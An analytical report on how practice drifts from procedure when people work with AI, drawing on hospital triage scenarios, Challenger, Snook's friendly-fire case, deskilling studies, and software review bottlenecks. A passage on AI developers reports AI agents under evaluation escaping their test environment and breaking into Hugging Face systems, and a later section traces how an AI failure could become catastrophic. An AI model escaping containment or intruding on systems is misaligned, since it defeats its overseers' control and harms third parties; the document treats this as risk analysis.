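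In *Shadow AI and the Limits of Institutional Agility*, a commentary on the Swedish study, Rader and Brownstein (2026) argue that slow approval keeps this going. They want hospitals to approve useful tools faster, and openly enough for patients and staff to trust the decision.

People may hide their use of AI even when it is allowed. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It*, Xia, Constantinides and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 knowledge workers whose employers did not explicitly prohibit generative AI. Some still removed signs of its use from their work, and saw doing this well as proof of their expertise. Their colleagues therefore had fewer chances to learn from them.

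AI can also hide a person's doubts. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) used a language model to classify 1,250 short interviews about AI at work, and checked a sample by hand. About 30 per cent touched on using AI to cover up uncertainty, and in 93 per cent of those cases the worker created or allowed the effect. If an unsure clinician has a chatbot write the handover note, the note may sound confident. Even if every fact in it is correct, the ward then doesn't see the hesitation that would have prompted a second look.

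### Approval without reading and edits to suit the tool

Many hospitals now use AI to draft clinical notes from recorded conversations, and clinicians are supposed to read each draft before they approve it. *For the record*, a 2026 review of the technology, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Omissions are harder to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

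In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), physicians left 14.9 per cent of 960 AI-drafted notes unedited. The average share of words that each physician changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent. Physicians may have read the unedited notes carefully and found them correct, so these figures are only a reason to look closer. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (2026), clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. This could mean that the drafts were accurate but incomplete, or that people rarely question a sentence that is already there.

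Reading time is better evidence. The emergency department study estimated that reading its 248 drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 45 seconds each. A clinician who approves a draft of that length after five seconds has not read it. Programmers in a hurry can approve AI-written code just as quickly.

However, staff do not always approve AI output blindly. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (2026) reports that, in real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients and nearly always had to edit them before sending.

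People also change their own work to suit a tool. Lee, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Making AI Functional with Workarounds*, give an insider's account of a university project to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft Copilot about a fund's spending. The transaction log, which would pass 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, was too long for the model. The insider got the tool to work by writing a program that summarised the data first, but the tool then depended on an unofficial system outside the university's oversight. If that program left out a category of spending, someone asking Copilot about it would probably have no way to tell.

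Other edits are meant to get a particular result. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) cites research on warehouse workers who subverted their employer's metrics while appearing to comply. A triage clinician might learn that the assistant gives "chest tightness" a higher urgency than "chest discomfort", and type "chest tightness" whenever a patient looks ill. The patient is seen sooner, but the record no longer contains the patient's own words, and the hospital doesn't learn that the assistant underrates some heart attacks. The alarm that counts how often clinicians correct the assistant also becomes less reliable, because the log shows the two agreeing.

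### How to compare the procedure with the work

An assessor can make the comparison in five steps:

1. List the steps in the written procedure and mark those that the safety case relies on.
2. Watch people work, including at night and at weekends, and ask them to explain what they are doing. If clinicians skip a step in one case in 20, an observer who watches 60 cases has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing it happen. The cases should come from many clinicians, since habits differ.
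3. Compare the logs with the written process. Look for steps that are missing, out of order or too fast to be real, and for records that are suspiciously perfect.
4. For each skipped step, ask what it protected and who downstream depended on it. The people downstream should answer the second question themselves.
5. Decide whether to change the procedure, provide the protection in another way or stop the workaround. Then test the pairs again under the conditions in which they really work, and rewrite the safety case.

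Interviews alone are not enough. The trade magazine For The Record (2009) reported that when one American hospital investigated its barcode shortcuts, some staff did not see the shortcut as a safety issue and others believed their process was already as it should be. Teams at the hospital spent six weeks on surveys, interviews, reports and site inspections. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory quotes a review which found that different methods of detecting safety problems turn up mostly different problems, which is a good reason to combine them.

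People behave better when they know they are being observed. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020) used disguised observation at four Dutch hospitals to reduce this problem. A hospital that did the same to its own staff could lose their trust, so it may do better to promise that nobody will be disciplined for what observers see. *Aligning work-as-imagined and work-as-done using FRAM on a hospital ward* (Tresfon, Brunsveld-Reinders and colleagues, 2022) offers a roadmap for comparing procedures with practice. It is based on FRAM, a method for mapping the activities in a job and how each depends on the others.

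In the hospital group, clinicians accept half of all ratings without opening the record, according to the logs. Observers find that clinicians skip this step because each record takes 90 seconds to load, which adds up to an hour a day over 40 cases. The step protects patients from the assistant's errors. Ward staff also depend on it, because they take "triage complete" to mean that a clinician has read the record.

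If the hospital ordered clinicians to open every record, each would lose that hour, and many would soon find a way round the order. The hospital could instead show the most important test results next to the rating, and have the handover screen show whether anyone has opened the full record. It would then have to remeasure how many errors clinicians catch, because if the summary leaves out a blood test, all 100 of them will miss the same thing. It should also repeat the observations after a few months. Koppel and colleagues expected each change in technology to produce new workarounds, and an exception repeated often enough can become the normal way of working.

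## Detecting slow changes in working practice

Suppose that when the triage assistant was new, the hospital group's clinicians opened every patient's record before accepting a rating, and the share they open has since fallen by three percentage points a month. Each month's change adds only about one wrong rating a day, so no single month stands out and nobody makes a decision that looks dangerous. Nurses and senior doctors correct the wrong ratings at first. After 15 months, clinicians open 55 per cent of records and the group makes just over 20 wrong ratings a day, more than the nurses and senior doctors can correct.

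Researchers have explained this kind of drift in several ways, and each explanation gives an assessor something different to measure.

### Pressure towards a boundary

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, pictured work as movement inside a space with three boundaries. Crossing them means, respectively, that the organisation goes bankrupt, the workload is more than staff will accept, or people get hurt. Managers demand efficiency to avoid bankruptcy, and staff find easier ways to work to keep their workload acceptable. Both pressures tend to move practice towards the boundary where people get hurt. Safety campaigns counter these pressures, but only for as long as the campaigns continue.

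People often can't see the third boundary. A hazardous workplace usually has several layers of defence, so weakening one has no visible effect while the others hold. The position of the boundary also depends on what other people have done. If the hospital's clinicians open 70 per cent of records, they let through about 15 wrong ratings a day, which is within the 20 that their colleagues can correct. If managers then cut ward staff so that those colleagues can correct only 12, the clinicians are past the boundary without having changed how they work.

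Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. The people in charge of the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each tried to save time or money in their own department. None of them could see the combined effect. Rasmussen argued that if the final mistake had not set off the accident, another mistake probably would have later.

Rasmussen favoured making the boundary visible and letting staff practise working near it. Adding a safety margin alone may not help, because people tend to use it up. The hospital could show its clinicians how many wrong ratings their colleagues corrected each day, next to the number they can correct.

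### Warning signs that come to seem normal

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. It broke apart because an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of the booster rockets, failed. Engineers had seen hot gas damage these seals on earlier flights and had recorded it openly. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the engineers added heat-resistant putty, and NASA came to regard the problem as an acceptable risk because the shuttle kept returning.

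The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied these decisions in a 1996 book and called the process the normalization of deviance. At each review, engineers compared the latest damage with what they had accepted the time before, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to loosen it. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings were unconvincing at the time. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by one with little or none. Others were weak, because they arose from unusual circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became so frequent that it seemed to show that the machine was working as predicted.

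NASA did act when a danger was plain, as when it stopped flights to repair a cracked fuel duct. It also held a formal four-tier review before each launch, with open argument. But the senior reviewers relied on the project engineers for their information, so they approved what the engineers had already accepted. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, meaning that the way an organisation is divided up can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything.

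In Vaughan's account, as Psych Safety summarises it, the people who approved the launch broke no rules, so comparing their work with the written procedure would have revealed little. An assessor would have had to compare the current standard with the original one. The same applies to the hospital's records. An alarm that goes off when the share opened falls by more than five points in a month would miss a fall of three points a month. An alarm set 15 points below the original level would go off after five months.

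### Units that adapt separately

Scott Snook, an American army officer, developed a third account in *Friendly Fire* (2000). Its publisher, Princeton University Press, describes Snook's "practical drift" as the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure. The rules apply to a whole organisation, but each unit has its own tasks and finds its own ways to do them. This may cause no trouble while the units work apart, but it becomes dangerous when they have to work together and each assumes the others still follow the original rules.

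Snook's case was the loss of the two American Black Hawk helicopters in 1994. Two American F-15 fighters shot them down over northern Iraq, in a zone closed to Iraqi aircraft, and killed all 26 people on board. Leveson, Allen and Storey, in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, describe several local arrangements that contributed:

- Fighters were supposed to search the zone before other allied aircraft entered. The helicopters had an official exception because they often flew to a town just inside it, but nobody had told the fighter pilots.
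- The helicopters stayed on the radio frequency for aircraft outside the zone. Their commander understood this to be a safety measure, because they lacked the fighters' anti-jamming radios. The fighter pilots' orders did not tell them to switch to a mode the helicopters could receive.
- Air controllers were supposed to hand over aircraft entering the zone to a colleague. They had stopped doing this for helicopters, probably because these usually stayed near the edge.
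- The head of an F-16 squadron had made a point of obtaining the helicopters' schedules, but the F-15 squadron did not have them. The overall commander flew with the F-16s and assumed that every pilot had the same information.

These arrangements seemed safe until the helicopters flew deep into the zone. Snook partly blamed a broken computer terminal, which had separated two controllers who normally sat together. Leveson and colleagues replied that controllers didn't hand over helicopters even when they sat side by side.

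Individual components also failed. The lead fighter pilot misidentified the helicopters and fired without waiting for the approval the rules required. But even if the fighter pilots had followed every rule, they would not have learned about the exception.

Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) generalises the idea. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises Dekker as arguing that organisations under lasting competitive pressure move towards danger in small steps, each of which makes the next easier to justify.

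| Account | What moves practice | What an assessor can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Rasmussen | Pressure to save money and effort | Current practice with the point at which harm begins |
| Vaughan | Success despite repeated warning signs | The current standard with the original one |
| Snook | Separate adaptation by each unit | What one unit does with what the others think it does |
| Dekker | Lasting competition, through many small steps | The total change over years |

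### The organisations nobody investigates

Most of the evidence for these accounts comes from disasters. Investigators who know the outcome can pick out the steps that led to it. They seldom study organisations that took similar steps without an accident, so nobody knows how common such organisations are.

Suppose that four of a country's 100 hospital groups have a serious accident, and investigators find drift in three of the four. To tell whether accidents are more common among groups that have drifted, the investigators also need to know how many of the other 96 have drifted. If 75 of the 100 groups have drifted, the accident rate is the same among those that have (3 in 75) and those that have not (1 in 25). If only 20 have drifted, the rate is twelve times as high among them (3 in 20 against 1 in 80).

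Defenders of the idea can reply that some of the evidence predates the accident. NASA's engineers recorded the damage to the seals when it occurred, so Vaughan did not have to rely on memories coloured by the accident. The pattern also recurred before NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 after foam struck it during launch. Foam had come loose on earlier flights, and engineers had come to accept that as well. The investigation board found few differences between the organisational causes of the two accidents. However, Columbia is not an independent test of the idea, because it involved the same agency and Vaughan worked on the board's staff.

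A 2023 review by Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, cited by Barkett and colleagues, covered 33 studies and also found signs of normalised deviance in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. But researchers who look for this pattern are more likely to write about places where they find it. High-reliability research has the opposite problem, because it studied organisations with good records.

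The objection is much stronger against the claim that drift usually leads to accidents than against the claim that practice changes. A hospital can check its own logs for changes in practice, and a large change undermines its safety case even if no one has been hurt.

A proper test would follow many organisations, including those that never have an accident. Researchers would choose their measures and danger limits in advance, record practice regularly, and see whether the organisations that crossed the limits suffered more harm. Because serious accidents are rare, researchers would probably have to count uncorrected errors and near misses as well. If practice changed in no consistent direction, or if crossing the limits made no difference to the amount of harm, the results would count against the theory.

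Parts of the theory are easier to test by experiment. The hospital could cut the time records take to load from 90 seconds to five in a randomly chosen half of its departments. If Rasmussen is right, clinicians in those departments should open more records.

### Losing a skill that the AI usually supplies

Working with AI may also change what people can do without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that examine patients' bowels with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen. As part of a trial, they used it on some days and not others.

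The researchers compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer), fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 examinations.

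In the later period, doctors using the AI had a detection rate of 25.3 per cent. The AI appeared to help when compared with unaided examinations in the same months, but not when compared with the doctors' earlier unaided work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because the performance of their unaided group had already declined. A hospital that wants a fair baseline should test its clinicians before introducing the tool.

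The study was not randomised, and AI may not explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first. Busier doctors might find fewer growths without having lost any skill. The two centres with the highest detection rates also had the largest falls, which can happen by chance when an unusually high figure returns to normal. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed.

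Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, was surprised by the result and suspected over-reliance on AI, according to Fortune (2025). Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other study with direct evidence of lost clinical skill.

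A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

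| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first and last periods, which is reassuring but not conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The less experienced doctors were gaining practice throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 examinations or fewer in the last period.

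Pedersen and colleagues raise the same problem with a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it a reassuring signal.

The Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, it may have more to do with attention than with lost skill. A sudden outage would still be a concern for the hospital group, because its clinicians, like the Polish doctors, would be using the assistant one day and working without it the next.

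Suppose that clinicians working alone got one case in 200 wrong before the assistant arrived. That was 20 wrong ratings a day, about as many as nurses and senior doctors could correct. Two years later, the clinicians get one in 100 wrong when they work without it. As long as the assistant is running and they catch nine in ten of its errors, the group still makes four wrong ratings a day, so the daily figures show no change. Then the supplier's system fails. All 100 clinicians work alone on the same day and make 40 errors, 20 of which go uncorrected. If they also need 15 minutes a case instead of 12, they see only 3,200 of the day's 4,000 patients.

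When the assistant gives everyone the same bad advice, the hospital's remedy is to switch it off, so that remedy becomes less safe too. If the pair-level standard covers only work with the assistant, this is a composition failure. The hospital could prevent this by adding a minimum level of unaided performance to the standard and testing for it.

### The claim that AI developers are drifting

Barkett and colleagues argue that the companies building the most advanced AI are drifting the way NASA did. They draw on Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. They take four mechanisms from the research on such failures and look for each in AI companies.

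Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued that it was too cold to fly. By then, according to Barkett and colleagues, people who wanted a delay had to prove that a launch was unsafe, when those who wanted to launch should have had to prove that it was safe. The paper describes a similar reversal in AI companies, driven by competition among them and between the United States and China.

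False assurance from success means treating the absence of disaster as proof of safety. An AI company may release a model that passed its tests, see nothing go wrong, and conclude that both the model and the tests are sound. Structural secrecy would keep safety researchers' concerns from the people who decide on releases. As evidence, Barkett and colleagues cite researchers who left OpenAI and other companies and said publicly that products were taking priority over safety.

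The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees, acting on behalf of the American aviation regulator, did much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX. AI companies likewise write their own safety policies, run many of their own tests and decide whether the results should stop a release.

This comparison with Boeing is the most persuasive because anyone can check who writes and enforces the policies. But oversight can be weak without having eroded. Aviation had a mature regulator whose independence could decline, while Barkett and colleagues themselves describe AI governance as embryonic. To show drift, they would need evidence that companies once met a stricter standard.

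The other evidence has similar gaps. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of staff, though several independent accounts of the same change would be some evidence of it. Barkett and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026, when AI agents under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This was a serious containment failure, but it does not show whether OpenAI's precautions had weakened over time or had never been strong enough.

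Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their historical cases for the quality of the records, and that these cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster. They accept that the evidence from AI companies also fits organisations learning under difficult conditions. They also mention differences from the earlier cases. Engineers could inspect an O-ring and measure the damage, but it is often unclear whether odd behaviour by an AI model is a warning. AI companies also know far more about this kind of risk than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage, though this knowledge may not be enough to prevent it.

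One proposed test uses the published versions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety. If they are drifting, changes should follow competitive events, such as a rival's release, and the rules should become more permissive. The test is promising, but coincidences would be common. If rivals release an important model every month, every policy change will come within a month of a release. Researchers would have to decide beforehand which events count and how soon a response must follow. They would also have to examine the reasons for each change, because good evidence can justify relaxing a rule.

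The case so far is a plausible warning that companies can drift, but it doesn't establish that any particular company has. It does give companies a reason to require fresh evidence of safety before each release, and outsiders a reason to ask for that evidence.

### From a company's failure to a catastrophe

A failure at an AI company that has drifted won't necessarily become a catastrophe. Barkett and colleagues studied disasters after which investigators could work out what had happened and institutions could recover. But they argue that a large enough AI failure might leave no chance to recover or to learn from it.

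Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, break this kind of argument into stages. Something dangerous happens involving AI, it has serious effects in the real world, those effects spread widely, and attempts to stop them fail, causing a catastrophe for civilisation. The catastrophe becomes existential only if recovery also fails, so that humanity dies out, civilisation collapses for good, or people permanently lose meaningful influence over the future. Each stage needs its own evidence, so showing that a company ignored a warning does not establish that nobody could contain the result.

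Drift mainly affects the early stages, because it can weaken the tests, access limits and monitoring that should stop a dangerous model. The later stages depend on the AI having enough capability and access to important systems to cause harm on a vast scale, and on governments, other companies and the public failing to stop it.

Suppose five stages remain after the first failure, and each has an even chance of following the one before it. One failure in 32 would then lead to the final outcome. These numbers are only an illustration, and Sienicki and Sienicki do not estimate a probability of extinction. A calculation that treats the safeguards as independent could also be far too optimistic, because the same company may run the tests, the monitoring and the emergency shutdown, and the same pressure could weaken all of them.

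People might also gradually hand over important decisions to AI until they can no longer take them back, without any single disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not lead to this, since people may keep the power to overrule or replace the systems. The hospital's outage raises the same concern on a smaller scale, because an organisation may have the right to switch off its AI but no longer be able to manage without it.

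### Indicators and how they mislead

The hospital group can detect drift by tracking a few measures from the day a tool arrives and comparing each with its starting level as well as with last month's. The simplest is the override rate, the share of the assistant's ratings that clinicians change. At first they change about 36 ratings a day. If this falls to 18, they may have stopped checking, or the supplier may have improved the assistant.

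| Explanation | Assistant's errors a day | Share clinicians catch | Overrides a day | Wrong ratings that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has improved | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Clinicians check less | 40 | 45% | 18 | 22 |

The override rate is the same in both situations, even though one is more dangerous. To tell them apart, the hospital could have senior clinicians rate a random sample of cases without seeing the assistant's answer. A steady override rate can also be misleading if the assistant has become worse and clinicians are catching a smaller share of its errors.

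Time per review can fall because people have stopped reading, but also because they have become quicker or the screen has become clearer. If clinicians spend two seconds on half of their cases and 118 seconds on the rest, the average is one minute, which looks acceptable. The hospital should therefore look at the share of very short reviews. It should also be careful about setting a minimum time, since staff can leave a record open while they do something else.

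Exceptions are easier to count. The hospital can list every temporary departure from its rules, with the reason, an expiry date and the other departments that rely on the rule. A rising number of exceptions renewed without new evidence is a warning. The Black Hawks' exception would have belonged on such a list, and recording who else relied on the rule would have prompted someone to tell the fighter pilots. But the list leaves out workarounds that nobody has approved, and a completed review does not prove safety either, as NASA's launch reviews showed. Sometimes a long-standing exception is better than the rule, and then the hospital should change the rule and test the human-AI pairs again.

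Of these measures, only drills without the assistant test the fallback directly. If each of the 100 clinicians rated 20 simulated cases alone, the group would make about ten errors in the 2,000 cases at an error rate of one in 200, and about 20 at one in 100. That difference is enough to suggest a problem across the group, but the results would show almost nothing about any one clinician, who would probably make no errors at either rate. Adding harder cases would reveal more about individuals, provided the hospital used equally hard ones each time.

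A drill on a quiet afternoon will also make the fallback look better than it would be on a busy winter evening. The hospital should hold some drills at busy times, with extra staff ready to protect patients, and measure both how many cases clinicians complete and how many they get right. Staff who know the date may practise beforehand. Their results would then be a poor guide to how they would perform in an unexpected outage, although the practice would leave them better prepared for one.

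## Checking whether review keeps up with the volume of AI-assisted work

The hospital group has its own programmers, who maintain the patient records, the handover screen and the alarm that counts how often clinicians overrule the triage assistant. Suppose they start using an AI coding tool. Each programmer now finishes more changes a day, of the same quality as before. A colleague still has to review every change before it goes live, but the group has hired no more reviewers.

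Senior clinicians who review doubtful cases could face the same problem. The evidence is better for software teams, because they adopted AI early and their tools log every change.

### Why a small increase can cause a long delay

Suppose the reviewers can check 50 changes a day and receive 40. They seem to have a fifth of their time to spare, but changes arrive irregularly and some take longer to read than others, so a queue forms whenever several arrive together. In a simple model, arrivals and review times both vary at random and all changes wait in one line for one review team. The average time from submission to approval is then:

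average time in days = 1 / (capacity per day − arrivals per day)

| Changes arriving a day | Share of capacity in use | Average time to approval | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 0.1 days | 4 |
| 45 | 90% | 0.2 days | 9 |
| 48 | 96% | 0.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 98% | 1 day | 49 |

Raising arrivals by a fifth, from 40 to 48 changes a day, makes approval take five times as long, and one more change a day doubles the time again. The exact figures depend on the assumptions. If every review took equally long, average approval times would be shorter but would still rise about fourfold, from 0.06 to 0.26 days.

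If more than 50 changes arrive each day, the backlog keeps growing unless the reviewers speed up. At 60 a day, it grows by ten a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days. To keep up with 60 in an eight-hour day, reviewers would have to cut the average review from 9.6 minutes to 8. No backlog would then appear, and managers may think that review is keeping pace. An assessor therefore has to look at the time per review as well as the queue length.

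More changes also create more ways for changes to affect one another. Doubling them from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900. If one pair in 10,000 conflicts, the expected number of conflicts roughly quadruples, from about 0.5 to 2. For example, one programmer might change how the handover screen stores the time of a patient's last examination while another writes an alarm that reads the old format, and each change could pass its own review.

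In practice, most changes can't affect each other because they concern separate parts of the software. If the hospital could divide its software into ten independent parts, with 20 of the 200 changes in each, only 1,900 pairs would remain, fewer than it had with 100 changes in one undivided system. Tight coupling between the parts would remove this benefit.

### What surveys of software teams found

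DORA, a research group at Google Cloud, measures software teams' throughput (how many changes reach users and how fast) and instability (how often releases go wrong). According to DXCoach's *AI Impact Brief*, DORA estimated in 2024 that a 25 per cent rise in AI adoption was associated with 1.5 per cent lower throughput and 7.2 per cent lower stability, although people rated the quality of their code slightly higher. Laura Tacho, quoted in the brief, blamed larger changes rather than bad code.

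DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in June and July 2025. This time, greater use of AI was associated with higher throughput, individual effectiveness and organisational performance, but still with more instability. DORA concluded that teams had adapted for speed before their systems could manage the faster work safely.

DORA measures instability with two ratios, the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned and follow an incident. When throughput rises along with these ratios, the number of failures grows faster than the ratios do. For example, if a team goes from 100 releases a month with 5 per cent failing to 150 with 6 per cent failing, its failure rate rises by a fifth, but its monthly failures rise from five to nine.

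This is what we would expect if individuals improved and the process around them did not. But DORA did not test any human-AI pairs, so some of the instability may come from worse code, which would be a component failure. The results are also correlations, and a team under pressure to deliver may both adopt more AI and break more things. People can also misjudge their own effectiveness. DORA's lead, Nathen Harvey (2025), says in *DORA 2025* that DORA went from four measures of delivery performance to five in 2025, so the results for the two years may not be strictly comparable.

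Harvey told TechTarget it was no surprise that speed improved before stability. If Harvey is right, stability should catch up, and another survey could have tested that. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA decided not to run one in 2026, so there is no annual report for that year.

DORA's guide to the financial return on AI, *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026), describes a "verification tax", the time developers spend checking generated code. It also warns that code written faster may pile up waiting for manual security reviews. DORA may be right to expect a temporary dip in performance at most organisations before they benefit, but it calls the depth and length of the dip unpredictable, so a manager could explain away almost any bad result as part of it. The hospital should decide in advance how many failed releases it will accept, and for how long.

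Another figure, that developers who use AI merge 98 per cent more changes into their team's shared code, comes from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering work. People often credit it to DORA instead, as in Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026*. A count of merged changes does not measure how many were useful or had to be undone.

### What programmers' tools record

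Logs don't rely on people to judge their own work accurately, but most published figures come from companies with something to sell. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026) cites Faros AI data on 22,000 developers, in which changes merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent. How much this matters depends on the starting level, since a rise of that size would take the unreviewed share from 3 per cent to about 4, or from 30 per cent to about 39.

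The same article cites a June 2026 survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, a software monitoring company. Of those surveyed, 94 per cent rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at review, yet 78 per cent reported more incidents that they traced to it. Both results could hold if changes that are sound individually cause trouble in combination, if AI-generated code looks better than it is, or if there is now so much of it that even a low failure rate produces more incidents. As paddo points out, neither data set links a reviewed change to its later failure. The hospital could tell which explanation applies only if its own records included that link.

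More recent data suggest that the problem is shifting from broken code to unfinished work. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) describes 22 million automated runs in August 2026 on CircleCI, a service that builds and tests software. The share of successful runs on teams' main code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were not delivering any faster. Activity on separate branches, where programmers develop changes before merging them, had risen by 40 per cent since the first quarter.

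Under Little's law, a rule from queueing theory, the amount of work in progress equals the completion rate multiplied by the average time each piece takes. If a team has 40 per cent more unfinished work and completes the same amount each day, each piece takes 40 per cent longer on average. Activity on branches is only a rough measure of unfinished work, but the pattern fits a queue in front of reviewers. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams in a JetBrains study also described pressure on reviews.

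### Amazon's retail outages in March 2026

Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. In the longest, on 5 March, shoppers could not check out, see prices or reach their accounts for six hours. On 10 March, Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge of the site's infrastructure, held a meeting to examine what had gone wrong. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) compares reports by the Financial Times and CNBC, both based on internal documents, with Amazon's reply.

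| Question | Press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Did AI contribute? | A draft for the meeting named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter; someone deleted the reference before the meeting | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
| Was the meeting unusual? | It was a "deep dive" into recent failures | It was a routine weekly review |
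| Did approval rules change? | Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for releases affecting the most critical parts of the site | Amazon introduced no new approval requirements for engineers who use AI tools |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. The deleted line concerned incidents over several months, while Amazon's reply appears to concern only the recent ones, so AI could have contributed to the longer series of incidents but to only one of the recent ones. The deletion is hard to interpret because an editor might have removed either an embarrassing finding or a claim that the evidence did not support.

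The disagreement over a new sign-off rule is sharper. Treadwell wrote that Amazon had not fully established safeguards for generative AI, and Roytburg interprets the message to engineers as meaning that AI-assisted changes would now receive more scrutiny. Amazon could have added checks for critical systems without making a special rule for AI users, which would make both statements literally true. To judge whether any extra checks helped, outsiders would need the number of incidents per release before and after March.

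In the one incident that Amazon attributed to an AI tool, an AI agent gave an engineer wrong advice based on an outdated internal wiki, and the engineer followed it. If the pair-level standard required engineers to confirm such advice, this was a component failure. But other engineers' agents may have been reading the same wiki, so correcting it would protect more people than retraining one engineer. A rule that senior staff must approve AI-written code would not have applied, because according to Amazon, AI had not written any of the code involved.

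Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October 2025. Losing experienced staff could reduce an organisation's capacity to review work, whether or not it uses AI. The reports don't show that the cuts caused the outages, but an investigator would have to rule them out before blaming the volume of AI-assisted changes.

### What Spotify changed

Monthly merged changes at Spotify more than doubled as its engineers adopted AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Many routine changes had already stopped going through human review. Spotify's *Coding Is No Longer the Constraint* reports more than 2.5 million automated maintenance changes over several years, most of which were merged without a person looking at them.

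In *AI Changed How Spotify Builds*, Singer, Spotify's head of technology, gives the company's account of what went wrong as the pace increased. Singer says the company's ways of measuring and maintaining quality have to keep up with AI-assisted code, but does not think such code is inherently worse.

On 24 June 2026, podcast episodes that normally appeared within minutes took hours. A scheduled batch job competed with new episodes for computing power, a recent quality improvement had increased the computing each episode needed, and a scheduling bug had cut the system's output by about 10 per cent. Singer describes the causes as ordinary and does not attribute them to AI.

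The queue formula shows how such modest changes can combine. With the hospital's illustrative figures of 40 arrivals a day and capacity for 50 reviews, the average time is 0.1 days. It rises to 0.2 days if capacity falls by 10 per cent, or to about 0.17 days if the workload rises by 10 per cent. Someone who tested each change separately would probably accept both. But if both happen together, 44 reviews arrive each day for a team that can handle 45, and the average time reaches a full day.

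Spotify's failure was partly due to a fault in one component, the scheduling bug. But the extra computing per episode resulted from a deliberate improvement, and a reviewer looking only at that improvement might have had no reason to reject it.

Two other problems at Spotify were more like the hospital's. An automated upgrade passed every check but failed when real users depended on it. Small faults in the mobile app also built up over many releases, each of which looked healthy on its own. Similarly, in the hospital's records, a fall of three percentage points a month never triggered an alarm set at five points.

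Spotify has since added monitoring that follows content from upload to publication, moved batch jobs to a lower priority, and expanded its ability to roll software back to the previous version. It also now schedules automated changes for when the team that owns the software is at work, so someone who understands it is there if it breaks. Scheduling changes this way costs almost nothing and would suit a hospital well.

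Most of these measures help engineers notice a failure and recover from it, whereas the controlled friction reported at Amazon would slow some changes before release. The two companies' accounts don't show which works better, because Singer gives no failure rates from before and after the new measures, and the companies run very different services.

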